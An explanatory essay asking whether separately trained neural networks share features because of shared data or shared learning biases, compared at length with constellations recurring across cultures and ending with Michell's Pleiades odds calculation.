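# Why Independently Trained Neural Networks Learn the Same Features: Shared Data or Shared Biases

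## What it means for a feature to recur, and two explanations of it

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples. Two networks can start from different random numbers, exchange nothing during training, and still develop internal parts that respond to the same things, such as a curved edge or the head of a dog, even though nobody designed those parts. Researchers have reported such matches for more than a decade and still disagree about the cause. The networks may develop the same parts because their training data contains the same regularities, or because networks of the same kind share built-in biases toward learning certain features.

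In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same design on the same ImageNet photographs, giving each a different random start. The networks finished within 0.2 percentage points of each other in accuracy. Comparing them unit by unit, the researchers found that some units in one network had nearly perfect counterparts in another, while others had none.

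### Networks, activations and features

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the numbers that arrive from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. In many image networks that function just turns negative totals into zero:

$$a_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j\Big)$$

The $x_i$ are the incoming numbers, the $w_{ji}$ are the weights of unit $j$, and $b_j$ is a constant. The weights begin as random numbers. Training runs examples through the network, measures the error in its output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and it repeats this many thousands of times. The number $a_j$ that a unit produces for a given input is its activation. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, a long list of numbers, which is the network's representation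 of that input. Similar inputs tend to get similar vectors. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* gives the example of a language model, where the vector for "dog" is near those for "pet", "bark" and "furry" and far from the one for "molasses".

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, usually as a single unit or as a direction in its activations. A direction is a weighted combination of units. Pick one number $v_j$ for each unit in a layer, and the strength of the feature on input $x$ is

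$$f(x) = \sum_j v_j\,a_j(x)$$

A single unit is the special case in which one $v_j$ is 1 and the rest are 0. The more general definition is necessary because a single unit can respond to unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

An early layer of InceptionV1 also contains a family of curve detectors, units that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each prefers one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Olah and colleagues had several independent reasons for calling them curve detectors. Images that they optimized to excite one of these units came out as curves. When they rotated a photograph that excited one detector, that detector's activation faded and the next one in the family became active. They also set all the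 weights by hand, following their account of how the detector works, and got a unit that behaved much like the original. For language, Blackwell's *Understanding Circuits in Large Language Models* gives the examples of features that become active only on mentions of code or only on legal terminology.

### When two features count as the same

A feature recurs when matching versions of it appear in networks that were trained separately. Truong and Phan (2026) point out in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* that such networks have no common numbering of their neurons. Swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's computation unchanged. Unit 37 in one network therefore has no special relation to unit 37 in another, and "the same feature" has to mean one that responds in the same way to the same inputs.

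The usual test feeds the same inputs to both networks and computes the correlation between a feature $f$ in one and a feature $g$ in the other:

$$r(f,g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-\mu_f)(g(x)-\mu_g)\big]}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_g}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each feature's mean and standard deviation over the inputs. A value of 1 means that the two features have a perfect positive linear relationship, and a value near 0 means that they have little or no linear relationship. Using this kind of measure, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that 1–5% of neurons recur across five GPT-2 language models trained from different random seeds.

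Two features can be highly correlated and still be different. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector, which would both be active on many of the same ordinary photographs. Only unusual inputs, such as a fur coat or a shaved dog, would distinguish them. So a claim that a feature recurs always depends on the inputs the researchers used.

Two networks can also agree in a looser sense if they arrange a set of inputs in the same way, with the same things close together and the same things far apart. Yao and Feucht (2024), in their course notes *Universality*, stress that this is different from claiming that individual neurons match. Two networks can have the same arrangement and no matching units if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other. For example, a rotation-like map can line up the word vectors of one human language with those of another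 (*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, 2026). Li and colleagues saw something similar in their image classifiers, where groups of units in different networks covered the same small set of properties but divided it up differently.

### From convergent learning to the universality conjecture

Li and colleagues introduced the term "convergent learning" in 2015. They asked whether networks that score equally well learn largely the same features or radically different ones. They found a shared core of features, plus rarer features that only some networks learn.

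In 2020 Olah and colleagues turned the idea into a general conjecture, the last of their three claims about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." (A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.) They called the claims deliberately speculative and compared them with three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third was badly wrong.

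Their evidence was thin, and they called it "anecdotal" themselves. They had seen curve detectors in four image classifiers (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), along with a less obvious feature, detectors for boundaries between fine detail and smooth texture. They had also seen a couple of such low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, instead of ImageNet. They wrote that a proper demonstration would characterize several features closely, show that those features and not merely correlated ones form in many models, and find the same pattern of weights between them in each model.

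Even a successful demonstration of that kind would not show whether shared data or shared biases caused the features to recur. All four classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, and both datasets consist of photographs. Since the networks and the data differ only a little, we would expect curve detectors under either explanation.

Later work suggests that features do recur across models, but not consistently. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* reports that for pairs of large vision models, a few hundred shared features are typically enough to reproduce 89–98% of the classification accuracy of the full circuits in both. But *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, which examines how language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare two numbers, shows that models can succeed at the same task using different mechanisms. Qwen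 models use much the same circuit at every size, with a few localized components carrying the relevant signal. In models from other families, the information emerges much earlier and is spread over many components.

### Data structure and inductive bias

Data structure means the regularities in the training data. Some of these come from the physical world. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) gives the example of statistical patterns that many kinds of images and sounds share, such as similar structure at several scales. Other regularities come from people. The same paper cites Zipf's law, the pattern in many languages by which a word's frequency falls regularly with its rank. ImageNet has a regularity more specific to one dataset, since its categories require a network to tell apart about a hundred kinds of dog. Olah and colleagues thought it unsurprising that a network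 trained on it devotes many neurons to dogs. A dog-head detector may recur across ImageNet classifiers as much because of the categories people chose as because of what dogs look like.

Inductive bias means whatever in the learner, apart from its data, makes it favour some solutions over others. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, use nearly the same definition. One source of bias is the architecture, the way the units connect. Convolutional networks can learn to classify images from less data than plain networks with no built-in treatment of position. Another source is the starting weights. Bencomo and colleagues cite a case in which a network with specially prepared starting weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, where the same architecture with ordinary random weights needed about 20,000.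 (The prepared weights came from earlier training on related tasks, so what counts as bias at one stage can itself be a product of data at an earlier one.)

Networks also tend to learn simple functions, and this third kind of bias matters more for recurrence. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), if several features in a dataset predict the right answer equally well, a network is likely to rely most on the most available one, meaning roughly the easiest to learn. Two networks with this bias would rely most on the same feature, and the data alone would not explain why it was that one.

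The two explanations can now be put as rival claims:

- **The data explanation.** Features match because the data contain a regularity that any competent learner would pick up. If so, a feature should survive a change of architecture or of optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), and it should disappear when someone removes the regularity from the data.
- **The bias explanation.** Features match because the networks share ways of learning, which steer them to the same solution among the many that the data would allow. If so, a feature should disappear when the learner changes, even though the data stay the same, and it may persist through large changes in the data.

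In one sense, both explanations are always true, because every useful feature requires a regularity in the data and a learner disposed to pick it up. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that no single learning strategy can generalize on completely arbitrary data. The dispute is over why networks agree, and whether that agreement disappears when the data change and the biases stay fixed, or when the biases change and the data stay fixed. There is no reason to expect the same answer for every feature.

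The 2015 experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, since its four networks had the same data and the same design. It shows only that the random start makes little difference for some features. Agreement across different datasets is better evidence, as Quanta Magazine explains, because networks trained on the same data may have picked up the same quirks of it. Agreement between models of text and models of images is better still, and it is part of the case for the Platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. But ruling out a shared bias requires changing the learner as well as the data.

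On these definitions, training data is not an inductive bias, but some work on vision models counts it as one. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) conclude that "no single inductive bias" accounts for the features that recur across models. Their list of biases consists of architecture, objective function and training data. The choice of dataset is therefore among the factors that failed to explain the result, and the conclusion does not favor the data explanation over one based on the learner's own preferences. Mahner and colleagues also suggest that the recurring features reflect the visual world itself. That is a data explanation, but it concerns what all the datasets have in common, which a comparison between datasets cannot easily test.

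A few cases are borderline. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) defines an inductive bias as a preference independent of the observed data, but also counts data augmentation (adding altered copies of the examples, such as mirrored photographs) and training curricula (choosing the order of the examples) as inductive biases. Both change what the network receives, so they belong with data structure, even though an engineer put the regularity there. In a training objective, the labels that people attach to examples are data, and the formula that turns a wrong answer into an error score is part of the learner.

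### The comparison with star groups

The night sky presents a version of the same puzzle, since many cultures have picked out the same asterisms, or groups of stars treated as a unit. *Perceptual grouping explains similarities in constellations across cultures* (Kemp, Hamacher and colleagues, 2020) accounts for many of the recurring groups in 27 cultures with a model that uses only the stars' brightness and their nearness to each other. The case is instructive because the recurrence is well documented and the perceiver's bias is an explicit procedure, which anyone can run on the sky to see how many groups it recovers. It has the same difficulty as the 2015 experiment, because these cultures were looking at largely the same stars. The question is easier to settle for networks, in principle, because researchers can retrain a network on different data but can't raise a culture under a different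 sky.

### What the answer changes for interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the internal parts of a network do. Olah and colleagues thought that much of the field's strategy depended on whether features recur across networks. If universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

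How widely such a table would apply depends on why features recur. If shared data is the cause, the table should hold for new architectures trained on similar data, and it would partly describe things in the world. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* draws the further conclusion that if the internal structure of networks mainly reflects the data, then studying networks means studying the data and whatever produced it, which for language is people. If shared biases are the cause, the table would describe the tendencies of a particular family of learners. It could go out of date with the next change of architecture, and it would be a mistake to infer the structure of the world from it, however many networks shared the features.

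Both explanations could also be partly right, and for a feature like the curve detector this is perhaps the natural first guess. Photographs contain curves, so the detector carries information about the world. But photographs also contain many other regularities, and the reason networks dedicate units to curves in particular may be the biases they share.

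## Why separate cultures pick out the same stars

Kemp and colleagues note that the Southern Cross is a stingray to the Yolngu of northern Australia, an anchor to the Tainui of Aotearoa/New Zealand and a curassow bird to the Lokono of the Guianas. These peoples see different things in the four stars, but they all group them together. One possible reason is that human vision groups stars in the same way everywhere. Another is that the grouping spread from one people to another or from a common source. A third is that some groups of stars are so conspicuous that any observer at all would find them.

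### Which groups recur

Kemp and colleagues took 22 sky cultures from Stellarium, a planetarium program, and five from ethnographic studies. They left out 20 other Stellarium systems that were poorly documented or closely related to one they already had. The Korean system, for example, was too close to the Chinese. They also dropped every star fainter than magnitude 4.5. Fainter stars have higher magnitudes, and the naked eye can see down to about 6.5. That left 918 stars and 605 asterisms.

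Cultures seldom agree on a group star for star, so the researchers needed a measure of partial agreement. For an asterism $a$ and a reference asterism $r$, they used

$$M(a,r)=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{shared}-\text{extra}}{\text{size of }r}\right)$$

Here "shared" is the number of stars in both groups, "extra" is the number of stars in $a$ but not in $r$, and the size of $r$ is its number of stars. For instance, the teapot consists of eight of the 17 stars above the brightness cut-off in the Western constellation Sagittarius, so its match with Sagittarius as the reference is $(8-0)/17$, or 0.47. If the formula also subtracted the nine stars that the teapot leaves out, the match would be zero, even though the two groups share eight stars. The measure isn't symmetric. With the teapot as the reference, Sagittarius has nine extra stars and scores zero.

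Kemp and colleagues scored each asterism by finding its best match in each of the 27 systems and averaging the match scores. The average includes the asterism's own culture, so a group of stars that no other culture picks out still scores 1/27, or about 0.04. They counted an asterism as recurring if it scored at least 0.2, which requires exact matches in six cultures or partial matches in more. By this standard, 28% of the 605 asterisms recur.

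Because the data lean towards the Northern Hemisphere and towards cultures with historical ties to the Western system, the researchers also computed a version that gives six world regions equal weight. The table shows a selection. Its last column gives the score of the grouping model described in the next part of this section, where 1 means the model reproduces the group exactly.

| Group | Score across cultures | Score with regions weighted equally | Model score |
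|---|---|---|---|
| Pleiades | 0.66 | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| Orion's Belt | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| Hyades | 0.61 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Big Dipper | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Southern Cross | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| Corona Borealis | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Castor and Pollux | 0.35 | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| Cassiopeia | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Delphinus | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| Southern Pointers | 0.24 | 0.34 | 1.0 |
| Square of Pegasus | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

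Earlier writers had usually named only a handful of shared groups, such as the Pleiades, Orion's Belt, the Big Dipper and the Southern Cross. The catalogue adds less famous ones like Delphinus and Corona Borealis. But even a conspicuous group isn't inevitable, since some Australian cultures name many individual stars and tend not to join them into figures.

### A model that uses only brightness and nearness

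Psychologists have long cited constellations as an example of perceptual grouping, mostly without testing the idea. Kemp and colleagues turned it into a procedure, the Graph Clustering model, which works in six steps:

1. It joins neighbouring stars with lines to form a network of triangles, using a standard method (Delaunay triangulation) that avoids thin triangles. It does this separately for stars brighter than magnitude 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5, and keeps the lines from all three networks. Two bright stars can therefore have a line between them even if fainter stars lie in the gap.
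2. It gives each line a brightness $b=e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the magnitude of the fainter of its two stars, and a proximity $p=e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the angle between them in degrees.
3. It weights the two quantities by raising $b$ to the power 3/4 and $p$ to the power 1/4.
4. It adjusts both for their surroundings. It multiplies each value by the median for the whole sky divided by the median within 60 degrees of the line.
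5. It multiplies brightness by proximity to get the strength of the line.
6. It keeps the $n$ strongest lines and deletes the rest. Any stars that remain connected form a group.

Leaving aside the local adjustment, the strength of a line comes to

$$s=e^{-(3m+d)/4}$$

so one magnitude of faintness costs as much as three degrees of distance. Two stars of magnitude 2 that are six degrees apart have as strong a link as two stars of magnitude 3 that are three degrees apart. Because $m$ refers to the fainter star, a brilliant star does not draw in its dim neighbours.

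The local adjustment matters in crowded parts of the sky, such as the region containing the Southern Cross. The median proximity there is high, so the adjustment weakens every line and only unusually close pairs stand out. Kemp and colleagues chose 60 degrees to match the extent of mid-peripheral vision.

As $n$ rises, small groups of stars appear and then merge into larger ones. Orion's Belt forms first and the rest of Orion joins it later, so no single value of $n$ can produce both the Belt as its own group and Orion as a whole.

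Only one number in the procedure was fitted to the cultural data, the 3-to-1 weighting of brightness over proximity. The procedure otherwise contains no information about animals, myths or the shapes that people drew. Kemp and colleagues chose the weighting by comparing the strength of each line with how often that line occurred in human asterisms. The correlation was highest, at 0.72, with a weighting of 3.5, and they rounded down to 3 because it did almost as well. Fitting a single number to 605 asterisms leaves little room for overfitting.

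### How much the model explains

For each human asterism, Kemp and colleagues tried every value of $n$ from 1 to 2,000 and recorded the best match score with any group the model formed. They counted the asterism as captured if this score reached 0.2. The model captured 98% of the recurring asterisms and 80% of all 605.

This standard is lenient. Kemp and colleagues call their 0.2 cut-off for recurrence "somewhat arbitrary", and they use the same number for the model. Any two stars inside a ten-star model group score 2/10 and pass. Each asterism also gets its best result out of 2,000 attempts. If 80% of all asterisms pass, passing can't by itself explain why some of them recur. Since the model captures 98% of the recurring asterisms and 80% of all asterisms, it must also capture about 73% of those that don't recur, and the gap between 98% and 73% is what needs explaining.

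The 2,000 attempts give the model less freedom than they seem to, though. An extra line creates a new group only if it connects stars that were not already connected, so 918 stars can yield at most 917 different groups over all values of $n$. The number of possible groups is far larger, with more than 420,000 pairs alone.

The model also does well on stricter tests. Kemp and colleagues list 26 distinct groups with a cross-cultural score of at least 0.2, and the model reproduces 14 of them exactly. Only one of the 26, a pair of stars in Pegasus, falls below the cut-off. With $n$ fixed at 320, the model forms 124 groups, and 27 of them are identical to an asterism in at least one culture. Ten of those 27 have Chinese names in the paper's list. The Chinese system has 161 asterisms, many of them tiny, so a few of these matches may be luck. A chance level for the 98% would help most, such as the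 share of asterisms that the procedure would capture with its line strengths shuffled. The paper instead compares whole models with one another on other measures.

In that comparison, the Graph Clustering model did better than every alternative, including versions of it without brightness, proximity or the local adjustment. *k*-means clustering, a standard method that divides points into a chosen number of compact clusters, covered the sky with clusters of roughly equal size that looked nothing like any of the 27 systems. CODE, an older psychological model that gives each star a zone of influence and groups stars whose zones overlap strongly enough, missed the widely spaced Big Dipper and grouped too many faint stars in the Milky Way.

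These failures show that the stars alone do not fix the grouping, since every procedure had the same stars and they formed different groups. The grouping also depends on an observer who prefers bright, close pairs and judges closeness by the surroundings, which supports a shared bias in the observers. But a version of *k*-means restricted to stars brighter than magnitude 2.9 also found Orion's Belt and the Southern Cross, though it missed the Big Dipper, which includes a fainter star of magnitude 3.3. The most compact bright groups seem to persist even when the rule changes a fair amount, so the arrangement of the stars explains more in those cases. This test is limited, however, because *k*-means is also a rule about nearness.

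The model's failures mostly involve large groups. It misses the Square of Pegasus and the lower arm of the Northern Cross because their stars are too far apart. The Dakota Race Track, a circle of stars from Gemini, Orion, Taurus and three other constellations, is also too large for the model. Many Chinese and Western asterisms score zero because both systems divide up nearly the whole visible sky, which requires grouping stars that nobody would otherwise put together.

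Kemp and colleagues also tried adding a preference for stars in a straight line and one for smooth curves, which psychologists call good continuation, but neither improved the model's fit. They still suspect that good continuation plays a part, because the model adds a stray star to the arc of Corona Borealis and breaks up the curved tail of Scorpius.

### People drawing on unfamiliar stars

People learn their culture's asterisms from each other, so even a perfect catalogue could not show how they would group stars without being taught. Two experiments come closer to showing this.

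In *The Perceptual Organization of Point Constellations*, Dry, Navarro and colleagues (2009) gave 12 psychology postgraduates dot patterns made from 30 of Ptolemy's constellations. The researchers flipped the patterns so that nobody would recognise them, and made all the dots the same size, which removed brightness as a cue. Each person joined the dots to show the structure they saw. The researchers then repeatedly split the participants into two halves and compared the lines each half had drawn. The correlations averaged between 0.89 and 0.98, depending on the constellation. About 80% of the lines in a modern star atlas also appeared in the drawings.

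About 82% of the lines people drew belonged to the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of lines that connects all the dots. Random dot patterns gave the same results, so memories of real constellations can't explain them. But participants saw the stars of one constellation at a time and had to use all of them, so the experiment didn't test the hardest part of the problem, which is picking a group out of a full sky.

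Kelly, Kemp and colleagues (2023), in *Visual perception principles in constellation creation in individuals*, asked visitors at a public science event in Melbourne to draw their own constellations. They projected 79 stars onto the ceiling of a dark room, showing a part of the southern sky around Carina and Vela that most people don't know. Each of 189 visitors drew one constellation by tapping stars in sequence on their own device. The researchers discarded 20 responses that were tests, nonsense or inappropriate, which left 169. Many of these people chose the same stars, especially four in the middle of the field, which one participant called "Jason's cross".

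Kelly and colleagues then tried to predict how often people would choose each single star, pair, triple and set of four, including combinations that nobody had chosen. The predictions correlated with the actual counts at 0.49 for both single stars and pairs, 0.22 for triples and 0.18 for sets of four. Squaring these correlations suggests that the predictions account for roughly a quarter of the variation for single stars and pairs, but only 3% for sets of four. One of the largest stars in the field received no taps.

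The experiment found two influences that the Graph Clustering model does not include. People preferred triples that were close to a straight line, and triples with even gaps between the stars. The experiment again found no clear support for good continuation.

Distance also predicted the choice of pairs somewhat better than brightness did. This may still be consistent with the 3-to-1 weighting in favour of brightness, because Kelly and colleagues put their measures on a common scale, whereas the weighting applies to raw magnitudes and degrees. Distances between stars vary over a much wider range of numbers than magnitudes do.

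Kelly and colleagues conclude from these results that shared constellations originate "not in our history but in our human nature". The experiment can't establish that, because it tested only one audience in one city with one field of stars. The participants had no chance to learn these particular groups, but they had grown up with pictures of constellations and probably shared ideas about what one should look like. The experiment shows that people can agree on groups without having learned them. Showing that the agreement holds across cultures would require repeating the experiment with people from very different ones.

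### Copying as the rival explanation

The best-studied case of transmission is the cosmic hunt, a family of stories in which some stars are hunters and others their prey. Berezkin, in *The Cosmic Hunt*, follows one version from western Siberia to North America. The three stars in the handle of the Big Dipper are hunters, and the bowl is the elk or bear they are chasing. Alcor, a very faint star, is beside the middle star of the handle. The Khanty, Selkup and Ket of Siberia and the Seneca and Cherokee of North America all say it is a cooking pot that one of the hunters carries. Other peoples on both continents say it is a dog.

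Berezkin argues that the idea of a dim star as a cooking pot can't have arisen twice, because nothing about the star suggests a pot. The Big Dipper's visibility doesn't explain the story either, since the Dipper plays no part in the hunts told in the Arctic, where it is easiest to see. In a second version of the hunt, Orion's Belt is three deer, antelopes or mountain sheep, and the hunter's arrow is Betelgeuse or the stars of Orion's head. Berezkin grants that different peoples could independently turn three stars in a row into three animals, but he thinks the arrow is too specific to be a coincidence.

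Berezkin infers that migrants took both versions across the Bering Strait. *Comparing Constellations across Cultures* (Kemp, Hamacher and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the bear story may have reached North America with its first settlers, about 14,000 years ago. If so, people were already cooking in some kind of pot before they crossed. Berezkin points out that vessels of wood or skin are older than ceramics, but he does not resolve the problem.

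Other researchers have applied methods from evolutionary biology to such stories. *A Cosmic Hunt in the Berber sky* (d'Huy, 2013) treats the hunt as a Palaeolithic story that changed as it was passed down, much as a species does. *Computational Approaches to Myths Analysis* (Thuillard, Le Quellec and d'Huy, 2018) compares 175 versions and describes the story as nearly worldwide, whereas Berezkin finds it rare or absent outside the Americas and northern and central Eurasia. How far the story spread probably depends on how loosely one defines it.

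Berezkin's reasoning also applies to star groups. A detail that two cultures share is good evidence of copying only if it is arbitrary, because anyone might come up with an obvious one. If a simple rule about brightness and nearness produces Orion's Belt, then finding it in two cultures is almost no evidence that they were in contact. Groups that recur across cultures but that the model fails to find are more informative. One example is the pair of stars in Pegasus, which has a cross-cultural score of 0.21 and a model score of 0.04. Its cross-cultural score stays at 0.21 when all regions count equally, so the pair isn't just a European habit. Cultures may have copied it from each other, or people may have a way of grouping widely spaced stars that the model lacks.

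Transmission also creates a statistical problem. If five systems descend from one source, a single decision to group some stars counts five times. Kemp and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding close relatives and reweighting the regions, but they could not remove it. Western constellations come partly from Babylonia, and both systems are in the data. Researchers have also read Western constellations into other systems. The Belarusian system scores high partly because the people who documented it assumed that some of its asterisms are the same as Western ones such as Draco and Gemini. Most systems match other cultures better than they match the model, which could reflect shared history or grouping rules that the model leaves out.

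The Chinese system has only distant historical links to most of the others and resembles them least, yet the model reproduces 55 of its 161 asterisms exactly. It also exactly reproduces 13 of 20 Arabic asterisms and 19 of 38 from the Marshall Islands. Copying can't easily explain why cultures so far apart often group the same stars as a model that uses no information about any of them.

*The network signature of constellation line figures* (Bucur, 2022) gives similar evidence from a larger study of line figures, the lines that people draw between the stars of a group. It compares 1,802 figures from 56 sky cultures by 19 features, such as size, sharpness of angles and brightness. Figures of Chinese ancestry resembled each other, and so did those of Mesopotamian and Greek ancestry. But the largest cluster consisted mainly of oral traditions from the Americas, Europe, Asia and the Pacific, whose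 similarities did not follow ancestry. The data behind this cluster are weaker than the rest, because the lines for many American cultures are recent interpretations of groups that had none, and the records of oral traditions are incomplete and may favour bright stars. Some of the resemblance could therefore come from the people who wrote the traditions down.

### Groups, figures and stories

A culture may owe its groups to perception and its stories to its neighbours. In an interview for Cosmos' *Step aside ancient aliens*, Charles Kemp assigned the grouping of stars to mid-level vision and the interpretation of a group to high-level vision. On this view people everywhere start with similar candidate groups, and each community decides which of them to name and what they mean. (Why human vision groups things this way, and whether the stars in a group are actually near each other in space,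 are separate matters.)

The figures that cultures draw vary more than the groups of stars they pick out. For each of the 72 stars that occur most often in the data, Bucur measured how varied the figures containing it are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 35% of the stars scored below 0.5, which is the midpoint of the scale but has no special meaning. The lowest score, 0.325, belongs to a star in the tail of Scorpius, where most cultures draw a chain because the bright stars form a long one. Betelgeuse, in Orion's shoulder, scores 0.818, and its 31 figures include almost every type of shape.

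This is compatible with the close agreement that Dry and colleagues found, because their participants all had to connect the same set of dots. Cultures choose which stars to include, so two figures that share Betelgeuse may have few other stars in common. It is also compatible with the recurrence of Orion's Belt, since the same three stars can be part of a plough in one culture and a hand in another.

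Cultures also give the same stars different meanings. In their commentary, Kemp and colleagues collected interpretations of Corona Borealis, a small arc of stars. The Greeks and the Marshall Islanders see a wreath, the Chinese a prison, the Micmac a bear's den and the Pawnee a council of chiefs. The arc may explain the wreaths, but it can't explain what the Marshall Islanders say about theirs. They link Corona Borealis and its southern counterpart, Corona Australis, with two clans. They say the stars of Corona Borealis are uneven because the members of one clan never agree, and those of Corona Australis are regular because the other clan is united.

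In *Parallels in the Symbolism of Star Constellations*, Bucur (2023) tried to separate the influence of shape from that of culture, using 2,003 constellations from 82 cultures. Bucur sorted the cultures into 11 lineages and looked for meanings that recur in the same part of the sky across lineages. Western cultures, several in Mesoamerica and two in central India all see a scorpion in Scorpius. The shape of the star group is probably responsible, because contact is unlikely between such distant places, some of them recorded from before colonial times. In Polynesia and island Southeast Asia, the same stars are a stingray and a shark. Bucur thinks this idea may have spread between the two regions, which are neighbours and where people fish.

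The effect of shape is modest overall. A classifier given only the layout and brightness of the stars chose the right kind of meaning from 14 options about 37% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. Some of Bucur's attributions to shape are also open to doubt. Human figures recur in many parts of the sky, which Bucur attributes to star patterns so complex that people can draw a human figure of any size or style. But a pattern that allows almost any figure does little to explain why people chose a human one.

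A meaning that seems obvious may still have spread by copying. Nine of the cultures draw the four stars of the Southern Cross as a cross, and Bucur attributes most of this agreement to recent Western influence. In medieval Chinese records, these stars belong to larger asterisms with other meanings. The cross appears in Chinese records from after the 18th century, by which time Jesuit astronomers in Beijing had charted the southern sky.

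## When a perceived group is also a real one

Different cultures can group the same stars together even when those stars are far apart in space. The Southern Pointers, Alpha and Beta Centauri, recur as a pair across cultures, and the Graph Clustering model reproduces the pair exactly. Alpha Centauri is a little over four light years from Earth, while Beta Centauri is several hundred. They look like neighbours only because they lie in nearly the same direction. The Pleiades also recur across cultures, and their stars really are close together.

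### Three meanings of structure

Explaining recurrence by saying that the sky has structure could mean that the stars form a pattern as we see them, that they are physically connected, or that the viewer follows a rule that selects some patterns over others.

An apparent pattern of stars depends on their directions and brightness. The three stars of Orion's Belt look about equally bright and nearly in a line, but only to observers in our part of space. In *An Inquiry into the Probable Parallax, and Magnitude of the Fixed Stars* (1767), the English clergyman and scientist John Michell imagined someone looking back at us from the Pleiades. On one of his estimates, the Sun and the stars around it would look like a faint cloud, with no single star bright enough to see with the naked eye.

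Stars are physically connected if gravity holds them together or if they formed together, whether or not anyone sees a pattern. *John Michell, the Pleiades, and Odds of 496,000 to 1* (Hughes and Cartwright, 2007) reports eight known components in the double star Beta Capricorni, and the naked eye can't separate most of them.

A selection rule belongs to the viewer. When the gaps in a grid of dots are twice as wide in one direction as in the other, people tend to see lines running in the direction of the narrower gaps. Feldman, Singh and Froyen point out that there is no "fact of the matter" about whether such dots really lie in rows or columns. The spacing is real, but the viewer organizes the dots into rows. Vision can even supply edges that aren't on the page. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Gestalt Perception* shows three black discs with pieces missing, arranged so that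 people see the edges of a white triangle lying on top of them.

The apparent pattern corresponds to structure in the data, and the selection rule corresponds to an inductive bias. A physical connection is one possible cause of that structure, but the data explanation requires only the apparent pattern. Inferring how the world is organized from shared features requires more, because a pattern can appear without a common cause.

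### Michell's calculation

Michell thought that astronomers had mostly drawn the constellations "merely arbitrarily", as an aid to memory, but that nature herself "seems to have distinguished [the stars] into groups". According to Hughes and Cartwright, astronomers had until then assumed that double stars were chance alignments. Michell tried to show that some groups were too tight to be explained by chance, by calculating how probable they would be if every star were equally likely to be anywhere in the sky.

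1. He measured the sky in minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree). On that scale the celestial sphere has a diameter $D$ of 6,875.5 and a surface area of $\pi D^2$. A small circle of radius $r$ has an area of $\pi r^2$, so a randomly placed star has a probability of $(r/D)^2$ of landing within $r$ of a given star. For a radius of one degree, this is 1 in 13,131.

2. If there are $n$ stars, the probability that at least one of them lands within $r$ of the given star is

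$$1-\left(1-\frac{r^2}{D^2}\right)^{n}$$

3. For the Pleiades, he chose the star Maia as his reference point and measured the distances to the other five bright stars. He assumed that the whole sky contained 1,500 stars at least as bright as the faintest of the six, Taygeta. This gave a probability for each distance:

| Star | Distance from Maia (minutes of arc) | Probability that some star is this close |
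|---|---|---|
| Taygeta | 11 | 0.003827 |
| Electra | 19.5 | 0.011982 |
| Merope | 24.5 | 0.017494 |
| Alcyone | 27 | 0.022852 |
| Atlas | 49 | 0.073234 |

4. He multiplied the five probabilities together and got about 1 in 744,880,000.

5. Any of the 1,500 stars could have been at the centre of such a group, so he allowed for 1,500 opportunities:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{744{,}880{,}000}\right)^{1500}\approx\frac{1}{496{,}000}$$

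Hughes and Cartwright got 1 in 458,000 when they repeated the calculation with a modern calculator, and they attributed the difference to rounding. Nearly all of the difference comes from Merope, whose probability should be about 0.0189.

Michell's estimate of the number of stars matters much more. Hughes and Cartwright estimate that about 720 stars are as bright as Taygeta, roughly half his figure. Because this number enters the calculation six times, the correction lengthens the odds to 1 in 36 million.

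The method also contains a mistake. Hughes and Cartwright show that a modern astronomer would divide the sky into 52,524 patches the size of the Pleiades and use the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of finding exactly $k$ stars in a patch where the average is $\lambda$:

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{k}}{k!}$$

With 720 stars in the sky, the average patch contains 0.0137 of them. The probability of finding six in a particular patch is $9.1\times10^{-15}$, and the probability of finding six in any of the patches is about 1 in 2.1 billion. Michell's algebra leaves out the division by $k!$, which is 720 for six stars, so in effect he counted the same six stars in every possible order. The two results differ by less than a factor of 720 because his circles around Maia cover less sky, on average, than the patches. The patch calculation also misses tight groups that straddle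 two patches, so a chance group is more likely than the formula suggests, but nowhere near likely enough to change the conclusion.

### Randomness and hindsight

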